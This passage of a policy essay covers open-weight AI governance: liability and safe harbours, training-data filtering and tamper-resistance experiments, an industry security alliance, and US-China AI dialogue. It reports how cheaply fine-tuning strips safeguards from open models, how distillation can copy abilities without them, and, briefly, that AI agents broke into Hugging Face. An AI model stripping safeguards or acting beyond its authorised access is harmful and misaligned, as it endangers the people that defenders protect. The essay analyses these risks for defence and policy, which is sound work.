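Open weights make one part of an audit much easier, because anyone can check the refusal rate that Alder reported. The results also last longer, because a downloaded file does not change. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI service can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the service. However, a finding about the downloaded file does not carry over to Birch's version.

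The weights reveal much less about Alder's conduct. They do not show what was in the training data, whether Alder ran a tampering test and set the result aside, who argued against the release, or whether Alder has a stronger model that it has not published. A court deciding whether Alder was careless would want to know these things.

Independent testers also need legal protection. Stanford HAI notes that people who look for flaws in ordinary software are protected by company promises, established disclosure customs and Justice Department safeguards, while AI researchers have nothing comparable. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for this kind of protection, known as a safe harbour. Brundage and colleagues support one for good-faith auditing, provided auditors follow established best practices.

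Audits could also reach foreign developers that American courts cannot. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when buying AI, especially for health and defence. If a public hospital could buy Kimi K3 hosting only after the model had been audited, the host would have a reason to ask Moonshot for an audit.

### Who pays for the harm

Liability is the duty to pay for harm. A developer that expects to pay for a disaster has a reason to test properly, even if CAISI is short of staff and no inspector visits. The Institute for Security and Technology describes liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations.

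American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*a precaution is required if its cost < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm*

Suppose a tampering test and a delay would have cost Alder $1 million and reduced the chance of a $30 million attack by 10 percentage points. The expected saving is $3 million, so Alder was careless to skip them. But if the criminal could have downloaded an equally capable model from someone else, the delay would have barely reduced the chance of harm, and Alder would probably win. Developers justify releases by arguing that they add little marginal risk, and that argument could become their main defence in court. Each developer could point to the others' models, and the hospital would recover nothing from any of them.

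Strict liability would avoid this argument by making Alder pay whether or not it was careless. But most people who use Alder's weights pay it nothing, and Alder cannot limit what they do. One successful claim could cost Alder more than it earned from the model, so its safest response would be to stop publishing weights, even for harmless models. Making Birch pay is fairer, since Birch deliberately removed the refusals, but Birch doesn't have the money. If Birch advertised the model as uncensored, Cedar could have noticed. Cedar should bear some of the loss if it ignored that label and an official test had already found the model dangerous.

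A safe harbour protects a company from some legal claim if it meets certain conditions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, the best-known recent proposal of this kind for open weights, covers antitrust claims rather than claims like the hospital's. The leading laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including copying of their models by Chinese competitors. The proposal would require a laboratory that accepted this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation.

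The laboratories' worry is genuine. Just Security reports that company lawyers won't let researchers contact their counterparts elsewhere about security problems because the law is too unclear, and that small start-ups may find this even harder. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies had asked for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development, a request others see as self-serving. The Manhattan Institute's trade at least gives the public something in return.

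Antitrust protection would not help the hospital, however, because it does not change who owes damages after an attack. The hospital would still bear any loss it could not recover before. More companies would publish strong models, and the schedule would pressure evaluators to pass them. A laboratory should therefore keep its protection if it submits a model on time but withholds it because it fails the evaluation.

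In its comments to NTIA, the consumer group Public Knowledge (2024) discussed a safe harbour for open models based on certification and testing, which is closer to the hospital's problem. A developer that passed approved tests would get some protection from lawsuits. Developers could plan with more confidence, and small ones would not have to fear ruin. But a model that passed could still cause harm, and if the protection were complete, the hospital and its insurer would pay for everything the tests missed.

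A narrower version seems better. Alder could limit the damages it owes by running a tampering test, publishing the result and letting auditors see the records. It would lose that limit if it had hidden a bad result. The limit should not apply to Birch, who removed the safeguards on purpose. A limit alone would leave the hospital to bear any losses above it, so developers and large hosts could pay into a fund to cover such losses for victims, in proportion to what they earn from open-weight models.

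## Building safeguards and defensive tools together

A compensation fund pays only after someone has suffered harm. Preventing the harm requires better defences for likely victims and safeguards that are harder to remove, but no single company has much reason to pay for either.

Suppose a $10 million research project would produce a more durable safeguard, which would save each of ten open-weight developers $3 million in lawsuits and lost business. Together they would gain $30 million. But a developer that paid for the project alone would lose $7 million while the other nine read the results for free, so each waits for someone else to pay. Economists call such results a public good, because one company's use of them leaves just as much for everyone else, and it is hard to exclude those who did not pay. Two conditions come apart:

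*one company will pay alone if its own benefit > the cost*

*the project is worth doing if everyone's benefits added together > the cost*

Casper and colleagues describe private incentives to build robust safeguards for open models as limited. Many of the people who benefit from these safeguards, such as patients whose hospital avoids being hacked, are not developers. The work is also risky for researchers, since enough further training can undo any safeguard.

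Developers may not adopt a safeguard even when the research behind it is funded. The safeguard may make a model slightly worse at something customers want, and a developer that adopts it could lose customers to one that doesn't. Common thresholds or demands from large buyers could help with this problem in a way that more research funding could not.

### Sharing the cost

Governments can pay researchers directly and let everyone use the results. The UK does this through AISI, whose staff helped write Casper and colleagues' research agenda and have worked on some of the main experiments with durable safeguards. Public money suits this work because a government, unlike a company, has a reason to care about the people the safeguards protect, such as hospital patients.

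Computing power is a separate obstacle. Some safeguards have to be in place from the start of training, so testing them means training a model from scratch. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained the largest model in *DETER* on five graphics processors. It had about a billion weights, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used models almost seven times as large as DETER's largest, with outside help. The cloud company CoreWeave donated processors to EleutherAI, a research group that led the project with AISI, and the team ran its tampering tests on Isambard, a British research cluster. A public scheme could offer such help routinely, on condition that researchers publish their failures as well as their successes.

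Companies can also pool engineering work. This is easiest for things that every developer needs and none sells, such as test questions. The biology dataset and tests that O'Brien and colleagues used are part of WMDP, a larger collection that cost more than $200,000 to make. Many other teams have used the biology test to compare safeguards. NVIDIA wants companies and governments to invest in more such shared resources, including attack simulators.

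### Sixteen open problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They group the problems by stage, from choosing the training data to tracing copies after release.

| Stage | What researchers do not yet know how to do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Tell which kinds of harm filtering prevents; filter across languages, media and larger models; predict when dangerous skills will emerge from harmless data |
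| Training methods | Remove knowledge durably; replace a model's hazardous knowledge with false beliefs without side effects; stop a model from using harmful documents that a user supplies |
| Tampering tests | Build common benchmarks; choose the modifications that reveal the worst case; find out which attacks and defences matter most; test thousands of models |
| Staged release | Protect the withheld part of a model that runs partly on the developer's servers; make such split models cheap and fast enough; use special hardware or encryption |
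| Tracing | Make watermarks that survive changes to a model; work out models' ancestry at scale; prove how a developer trained a model |

A good laboratory could make progress on many of these alone, for instance by inventing a better way to remove knowledge. Others need joint work. A common benchmark is useful only if many developers run it. Several teams could divide up the testing of the many combinations of attack and defence and publish the results in one place. Testing thousands of models requires both the hosts that store them and the institutes that know what to test for. With current methods, tracing the ancestry of models across a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, so the host is best placed to organise it. Finding hazardous text in Korean or Arabic requires people who read those languages, and a laboratory whose staff read only English will miss it.

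The easiest way for developers to cooperate is to report the safety work they have already done. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. For six, they found some mention of selecting training data or similar work for safety, in some cases no more than three sentences long. They found no mention of training a model to resist tampering. The developers may have done more than they reported, but others cannot learn from that work unless it is disclosed.

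### Keeping knowledge out of a model

Safeguards that developers add after training are often easy to undo. According to Casper and colleagues, even the best safeguards tested by outsiders have lasted only several hundred steps of further training, where each step is one small adjustment to the weights. They probably fail because late training hides knowledge that the model still has.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop the model from acquiring the knowledge in the first place. They gathered terms common in scientific papers related to biological threats, then used a simple program to find training documents containing at least two of these terms. In one version, they removed all of those documents, about 8% of the main training data. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could be kept. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing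 as the training.

The team then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, but no better than guessing on the stricter of two biology tests. When the team tried to restore the missing knowledge, the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not bring the knowledge back.

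Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original biology test, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Even so, multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless biology only roughly measure a model's ability to help with a weapon, and the models tested were much weaker than the ones companies sell.

Filtering also does not address some dangers, such as a model's ability to use hazardous documents that someone gives it. One added safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and gave it such documents. Teaching the model false biology was not clearly better than filtering. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for habits such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which a model can learn from almost anything.

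Filtering training data may not work well against hacking either. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit harmful skills that are closely tied to useful ones, and attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge of software. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro was therefore an experiment that might not work. Results can also depend on how the filtering is done. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering in gpt-oss was ineffective, but developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure why.

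### What the 2026 experiments added

Later work suggests that filtering is useful but cheap to reverse. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at AISI, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of ordinary text. The filtered models were worse at tasks involving viral proteins and almost unchanged on others, and the difference grew with model size. But further training restored the lost ability. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79 in computing.

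Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues think getting this data could be the main obstacle, because dangerous material should be harder to assemble than their fairly harmless test set, but nobody has measured how much harder. A filter is therefore most promising where the removed knowledge would be hard for an attacker to collect again.

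Glarou and Jaggi combined filtering with a second safeguard. They removed medical text, a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, from the training data, and after every 50 steps of ordinary training they took one step that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. Restoring the missing knowledge in their largest model took 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. That is a 20-fold difference, up from 3-fold in the smallest model. General ability declined little, although performance in biology fell somewhat more than it did under filtering alone.

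The twentyfold increase starts from a very small number, and those 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's training data. The trend with model size is encouraging, but it comes from four models, all tiny by commercial standards. Someone with access to a large cluster should repeat the experiment. It is a good candidate for public computing time because the method and code are already public.

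None of these barriers would stop a determined group. They are more useful for people who modify models for honest purposes. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on its contracts might easily weaken the model's refusals, but it won't accidentally bring back knowledge of biological threats. However, filtering also takes knowledge away from honest scientists. In the protein experiment, most of the lost ability concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV.

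### The Open Secure AI Alliance

If safeguards inside a model can only slow attackers down, their targets need better tools. On July 24, 2026, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies signed an open letter in support of open-weight models. Three days later, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to build defensive tools that anyone can inspect and adapt.

*Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (Linux Foundation, 2026) describes a letter that argues governments should respond to the risks of open weights by strengthening the open ecosystem rather than by prohibition. The Linux Foundation, which looks after much of the world's shared software, signed the letter. It concedes that modified models can be hard to trace, but says that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness has made ordinary software safer.

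The comparison with software is only partly convincing. A programmer can read a program's code, find a mistake and send everyone the correction, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and a corrected model does not replace the dangerous copies. The argument is much stronger for the software around a model, such as the program that controls which files an AI agent may open, and the alliance has concentrated on this kind of software.

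*Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (Axios) reported that Google and OpenAI had added their names to the letter but Anthropic had not. *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* (Cawley, 2026) reported that none of the three had joined the alliance. Meta signed the letter but is not on the alliance's list of partners. Alliance members are asked to contribute engineers and code, which signing the letter does not require. According to The Stack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's absence by citing the danger that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and he called for mandatory safety tests for all AI models.

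The alliance began with 37 organisations and had more than 120 by August 4, when Amazon joined. Its early contributions include:

- a research framework from NVIDIA that makes an AI agent's behaviour easier to test and trace
- Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for weights, which prevents a downloaded model from secretly running code
- a Microsoft system in which several AI agents look for software flaws and try to prove that attackers could exploit them
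- small Cisco models that locate known flaws in a company's code, described in NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*

These tools are useful, but Safetensors and several others existed long before the alliance, so the alliance itself has contributed less so far than the list suggests. Very little of the work makes a model's safeguards harder to remove. For example, Mistral released a model that detects unsafe content, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave such a filter out.

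Commercial interests help explain the choice. Axios observes that a company's business often predicts its view of open models. NVIDIA gains when more models create demand for its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they control. Some contributions are also tied to the contributor's own products. Cisco's system for governing agents runs on top of NVIDIA's, and CrowdStrike is adapting an NVIDIA model for its own security software.

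A company that profits when others use a public good has a reason to pay for it, which is one of the few ways such goods get built without taxes. But it will pay for the ones that help its sales. Businesses will buy more chips if they trust AI agents, so chipmakers have a reason to fund agent security. Safeguards that make open models harder to misuse do little for chip sales, so public funding should go to them first.

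### SAFE and the move to the Linux Foundation

The alliance's most ambitious proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, Red Hat and other members drafted it, and the Linux Foundation published it for comment on August 4. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a precedent. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence. SAFE would warn those affected, look for recurring failures, and publish reusable tests and recommended settings. It would cover both open and closed models, and no single company would control its governance.

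Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that the draft would have investigators record the versions of the model and its safeguards, the other companies' products involved, and a full timeline. This record would include much of what the OECD's form leaves out. If a model reached real systems during a test, SAFE might recommend blocking internet connections by default, as Frontier Security did after its Kimi K3 test, and stopping the agent automatically whenever its permissions were unclear.

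SAFE would depend on goodwill, however. Its draft emphasises learning over blame or enforcement, which should encourage engineers to speak up but gives reluctant companies no reason to do so. It would also miss a lot if the developers of the strongest models, including closed and Chinese ones, did not take part.

On September 2, NVIDIA handed the alliance over to the Linux Foundation. This was sensible, because rivals are more likely to report their failures to a neutral body than to a chip supplier. After the move, the Open Secure AI Alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a draft open for comment. The alliance has produced a collection of tools and a promising plan, but there is no public sign that SAFE has handled an incident yet.

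In November another Linux Foundation group, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), announced a guide to using AI to find and fix flaws. It also joined another coalition, MOSAIC, which works on common standards for AI security. Several groups are now writing guidance, so small software teams will need to know which to follow.

### Giving defenders a head start

Tools help most if defenders can use them before attackers have the same model. Under an early-access scheme, the developer would first offer a hosted version to the people who maintain widely used software. They would search their own code for flaws, write and test repairs, and send them out. Hospitals and other users would then have to install the repairs before the weights became public:

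*time to find + time to fix + time to install < time until the weights are public*

Suppose finding a flaw takes 5 days, fixing it takes 20, and most hospitals need another 60 to install the repair, so defenders need 85 days in total. A two-week delay, like the one before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, would end before the repair was ready. On AISI's shortest estimate, open models trail closed ones at hacking by four months. That would be enough time, but only if the maintainers could use the closed model from the first day.

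There is some evidence that AI speeds up the first part of this work. The alliance often cites Hugging Face, which used an open model to investigate its break-in within hours. But the software that made an attack possible still has to be repaired, and good evidence on the later steps is scarce and not reassuring. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack about two months before the attack began in May 2017, yet WannaCry still disrupted hospitals across England because many organisations had not installed it.

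Attackers may now exploit flaws faster. Laura Guazzelli, a security architect at OpenSSF, said in the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Welcomes New Members and Expands AI Security Resources* that AI has "collapsed the window between bug discovery and automated attack". Publishing a repair can itself show attackers where the flaw was, so a hospital that is slow to install it may be in more danger afterwards than before. Early access could make this worse if it uncovered many new flaws and nobody was available to fix them. Many maintainers of shared software are volunteers, and a better model would not give them more time for this work.

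An early-access scheme should therefore pay for fixing flaws as well as finding them. Governments and the companies that depend on the software could share the cost. A neutral body such as OpenSSF could choose the participants, which would address Z.ai's complaint that restricted access leaves out small security teams. Participants should use a hosted version of the model so that they cannot leak the weights.

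The developer could then publish how many serious flaws the participants found, how many they fixed, and how long the repairs took to reach most users. After a few such reports, developers could base the length of a delay on evidence. For example, if repairs typically took ten weeks to reach hospitals, a two-week delay would be too short.

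## Agreements between governments

A delay before release gives defenders time only if other capable developers wait too. China and the United States can't make each other's developers, such as Z.ai and Amazon, wait. But each government can set rules for its own developers, and governments can agree on what those rules should be. For open-weight models, the two countries that matter most are China, where most of the strongest ones are developed, and the United States, which has the strongest closed models and many of the largest model hosts.

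### The case for starting with open weights

President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, and their teams showed interest in cooperating on AI "guardrails". American media had reported that the planned topics included misuse of open-source tools by criminals and other non-state groups, though neither government confirmed this. In June, Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper argued in The Wire China that open-weight models were an unusually promising area for the two countries to start cooperating on. Loke studies China's AI policy, and Casper is a lead author of the list of 16 open problems.

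Loke and Casper first note that the United States and China both support open models. The American AI Action Plan endorses them as a source of innovation, and China has long treated them as central to its industrial strategy. Misuse could also harm both countries, because the files cross borders so easily. A disaster involving an open model, which Loke and Casper call a "Chernobyl Moment", would probably turn the public in both countries against such models. Researchers in either country can also download the weights and examine them, so neither government has to rely on the other's claims about what a model can do.

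They add that open weights fit poorly with the idea of a race that only one country can win. If Alibaba improves Qwen, an American start-up can build on the improvement the same day. They also think the two governments should hurry, because rules that each country writes alone will be harder to reconcile later.

### How well the argument holds up

Loke and Casper acknowledge that the American and Chinese governments value open models partly as a way to beat each other. Neither government necessarily wants the other's open models to succeed. Chinese policymakers see open weights as a way to soften the effect of American limits on chip exports, since foreign users who run a model on their own machines don't need Chinese chips. American officials worry about losing control of the technology that everyone else builds on.

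That is enough common ground for joint testing, which would let both sides keep publishing their models, but not for a threshold above which models couldn't be released. If the leading Chinese model scored just above the threshold and the leading American one just below it, Beijing would suspect that Washington had chosen the threshold to block the Chinese model.

The claim about misuse is stronger, because a copy of GLM-5.3 without safeguards can be used as effectively to attack a hospital in Chengdu as one in Chicago. China is more exposed in one respect, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. Chinese defenders therefore cannot officially use the best closed models to find flaws in the months before an open model catches up.

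But leaders do not always recognise that a danger is shared. In September, Xi told Trump that the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to China's account of their talks (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Someone who sees Chinese models as the threat will put more effort into staying ahead of them than into making them safer. Both states also run hacking operations, so each may prefer that some flaws stay unfixed.

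Inspecting published weights helps governments verify some promises more than others. Suppose two governments agree that none of their developers will publish a model that scores above 60% on a particular hacking test. Each can check compliance by downloading the models the other's developers release and running the test, without sending inspectors into a laboratory. But if they agree instead that developers will spend two weeks on tampering tests before a release, the downloaded weights would not show whether anyone had run the tests.

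Even with the promise that is easy to check, a government can discover a violation only once the weights are public and attackers have the model too. Arms inspectors, by contrast, can count missiles before anyone fires one. A government can then penalize the other side for breaking its word, but to catch the problem before the weights are released, foreign testers would need access to a hosted version, as the British and American institutes had with Kimi K3.

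### A technical working group

Loke and Casper propose a working group rather than a treaty. Policy and technical experts from the two countries would meet regularly, with advice from each country's leading developers. The group would begin by exchanging concerns and good practices. If that went well, it could draft shared standards for high-risk open-weight models and help clear up misunderstandings. Later it might prepare agreements on red lines, which are abilities or risks that neither country would accept in open or closed models.

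The United States could send people from CAISI. It is less clear whom China would send, because its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of universities, laboratories and other organisations rather than a single government testing institute. Chinese organisations do have the skills, however. Loke and Casper mention that a leading Chinese think tank with government ties has tested 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks.

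The group would need a concrete task beyond sharing concerns. It could ask each side to run the same public hacking test on both a Chinese model and an American one, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, and then meet to compare scores. Neither side would have to reveal secrets. Matching scores would give each side some reason to believe the other's next warning. If the scores differed, the testers could find out why before anything urgent depended on the answer.

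A group whose members disagree has an earlier example to follow. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, a joint statement by people with very different views on open release. The statement set out what they agreed on and listed the questions they could not settle. Most of them worked for American or European organisations, so their task was easier than it would be for Chinese and American officials. Still, a list of open questions would be a useful first document for a working group and would not commit anyone to anything.

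Loke and Casper warn that the United States and China will both be tempted to use safety standards against each other. For example, a standard written so that every Chinese model fails would help American sales more than it would improve safety. Testing models from both countries under identical settings, and publishing those settings, would make such bias harder to hide.

### What the two leaders agreed in September

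The US and Chinese governments had already begun to talk about AI, mostly through trade officials. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China as officials set stage* (2026) reports that on September 20, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, economic officials discussed a channel for communicating concerns about AI. Bessent led the US delegation and Vice Premier He Lifeng led China's. The AI exchange was part of consultations on economic and trade issues, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

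Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that, by the end of the visit, the two countries had agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and on a channel for AI-related incidents. Each government described these arrangements in a few sentences, and the two texts, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly on the dialogue's name and timing. The White House promised a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council promised an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November 2026".

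*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, both sides also agreed to call the technology super intelligence. The Chinese text uses the ordinary term throughout. The name hardly matters, but the governments will also have to agree on what "serious incident" means, which will be harder.

Neither text mentions open-weight models. Berkowitz pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what the two sides would tell each other. In *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. They argued that the two governments need to talk regularly before a crisis comes.

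Such a habit may be the most valuable thing the September agreement can produce. The same summit led to plans for a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries. Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact looked like an attempt to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). If regular contacts outlast a particular pair of leaders, officials could still use them to pass on warnings when relations between the leaders are bad.

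### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the November round took place. In October a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the responsible Chinese department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*. On November 10 Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. A week later the governments still had not announced a date for a separate session, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

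Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xinhua, 2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for stronger communication to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention a round of the dialogue, the incident channel or open models.

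The American side reported somewhat more. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both countries favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not gone into the definition. He also said he would not allow strong regulation that tried to suppress AI.

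Five days later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), still described the next round as scheduled for November. The leaders' next chance to discuss AI in person is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AI may not get much of their time there, because they will also have to settle tariffs and a trade truce that expires on January 10.

The two sides seem to have wanted somewhat different things from the round. Bessent expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would suit open-weight models well, since only testing beforehand can prevent a bad release.

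*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* was published by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. Citing a person involved in the Chinese negotiations, it said that China and the United States planned to make progress on specific problems in November. It suggested that the governments could agree on how to classify risks, including which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They could also decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. It also suggested bringing more countries into the discussion.

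The second subject is the most ambitious because it would introduce penalties for failing to report. An American president who rejects strong regulation at home is unlikely to accept penalties that a foreign government helped write. But the governments could agree on what should be reported and when without agreeing on penalties, and they need that agreement before they can use the channel sensibly.

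California state senator Jerry McNerney, quoted in the same article, thinks California could move first while federal cooperation goes slowly. The state already collects incident reports from large developers under SB 53, which it could share. But it can't make treaties with China, and it has no power over most of what a national government would want to discuss, such as intelligence about attacks.

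### An alert about an open-weight model

Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. This makes good sense for closed models. If the OpenAI agents that got into Hugging Face had broken into a bank in Shanghai instead, OpenAI would have worked out what had happened from its logs and told the US government, which could have told the Chinese government that the intrusion was an accident. Without that call, Chinese officials might have taken it for an American attack. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche raised this danger in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists because the two countries have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

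When an attack involves an open-weight model, the government that is supposed to send the alert may not know about it. If someone used a copy of Kimi K3 with its safeguards removed to shut down a power company in Ohio, Moonshot couldn't see the attack and so couldn't report it to the Chinese government. The US government would know about the attack, and its investigators may recognise the model as Chinese. They might then suspect the Chinese government, although anyone in the world could have downloaded the weights.

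The channel should therefore let the victim's government ask questions as well as let the developer's government make admissions. Washington could describe the attack, identify the version of the model as closely as possible and ask what Moonshot knows about it. Moonshot might recognise a derivative or suggest a way to detect its use. Beijing could not prove that no Chinese official was involved, but a quick and useful answer would be some evidence of good faith.

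Both governments also need a high threshold for alerts, since people misuse open models every day and officials would soon ignore alerts if every case triggered one. An attack that disrupts hospitals, electricity or payments in either country should qualify. So should a test result showing that a downloadable model can do something far more dangerous than any earlier one could. Although nobody has been hurt at that point, this warning would give the other government the most time to prepare.

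Diplomats could not run such a channel alone, because someone must be able to judge at any hour whether a report such as "the model reached step 17 of a simulated attack" is alarming. The governments could assign technical staff from their testing bodies to work with the duty officers, and practise with invented incidents. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has said that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. He also warned that distrust could hold it back.

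Abiri points out that an alert system helps only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the logical next topic is what developers must do before they release a powerful system. That is even more urgent for open weights, because a developer that receives a warning can switch off a closed model but not the copies of an open one that others have downloaded.

### Chips, copying and DeepSeek

The two governments are trying to cooperate while also trying to limit what they give each other. AsiaOne reported that on November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence, and that few Chinese buyers were ordering it.

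These controls make it harder for Chinese developers to accept safety requests. Testing a model's worst-case behavior takes computing power, so such tests would be especially burdensome for a developer that already lacks chips. If Washington made the request, the developer could easily see it as another attempt to slow its progress. The controls also strengthen China's reasons for publishing weights. Testing can still be a good idea, but American negotiators should expect Chinese companies to ask why they must use scarce chips on tests requested by the country that restricted their supply.

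Companies also accuse one another of copying models through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Distillation could give an open-weight model a closed model's skills without its safeguards, and anyone could then download the result. Whether or not the accusations are true, Anthropic will be slow to send private warnings about dangerous abilities to firms it believes have cheated it.

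In the other direction, Meta used Alibaba's Qwen, among other models, to train one of its own systems, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Global Times, 2026). Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, presents the comparison favourably, but the two cases differ. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under permissive licences, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid customers to train competing models on Claude's answers.

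The US Department of Homeland Security has also ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products and services from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove them from their computer systems, according to an Energy Department notice of October 27 reported by Global Times. The notice cited supply chain and data security risks, among others. The concern about data is strongest for DeepSeek's own online service, which receives whatever its users type. An agency that runs the weights on its own machines sends nothing to DeepSeek, although it would still have to check the model for hidden flaws.

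American companies are also selling Chinese models. In the same month, Amazon made GLM-5.3 generally available through its Bedrock service, Z.ai told Global Times. Microsoft already offered DeepSeek's R1. A Chinese warning about a flaw in GLM-5.3 would therefore matter to Amazon's American customers. Companies on both sides would lose money if the model failed, which is better evidence of a shared interest than anything the leaders said in Shenzhen.

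Companies also share some tools. In October the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, announced new projects, including one from OpenAI for communication between applications and models and one from Alibaba that provides isolated environments for AI agents. Engineers from rival countries can improve this kind of software together in public without a treaty.

The governments could also reach an agreement despite their rivalry. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, while both kept building nuclear weapons. Both wanted to avoid an accidental war, and the hotline did not require them to trust each other on other matters.

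### What rivals can safely share

A working group would soon have to decide what its members may tell each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers whether joint work on AI safety could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that two areas may be suitable for cooperation: methods for verifying claims about AI, and shared protocols, which are agreed procedures for tasks such as running a test.

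Their paper is about AI safety research in general. Applied to open-weight models, the same three dangers suggest something like this:

| What the governments might exchange | Danger | Sensible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test procedures and report formats | Very little, because they show how to measure an ability and not how to create it | Publish them |
| Scores of released models | Little, because the other side can repeat the test | Publish them with the exact settings |
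| Fingerprints of dangerous derivatives | They could help people look for those versions | Send them to model hosts privately |
| Secret test questions | A developer could train on them | Keep them and share only the scores |
| Ways around the safeguards of closed models | Attackers could use them at once | Tell the developer first |
| Unfixed flaws in ordinary software | Either state could use them for hacking | Tell the maker of the software |
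| The training that produced a jump in hacking skill | It would help the rival build the same skill | Withhold it, but warn that the jump is possible |

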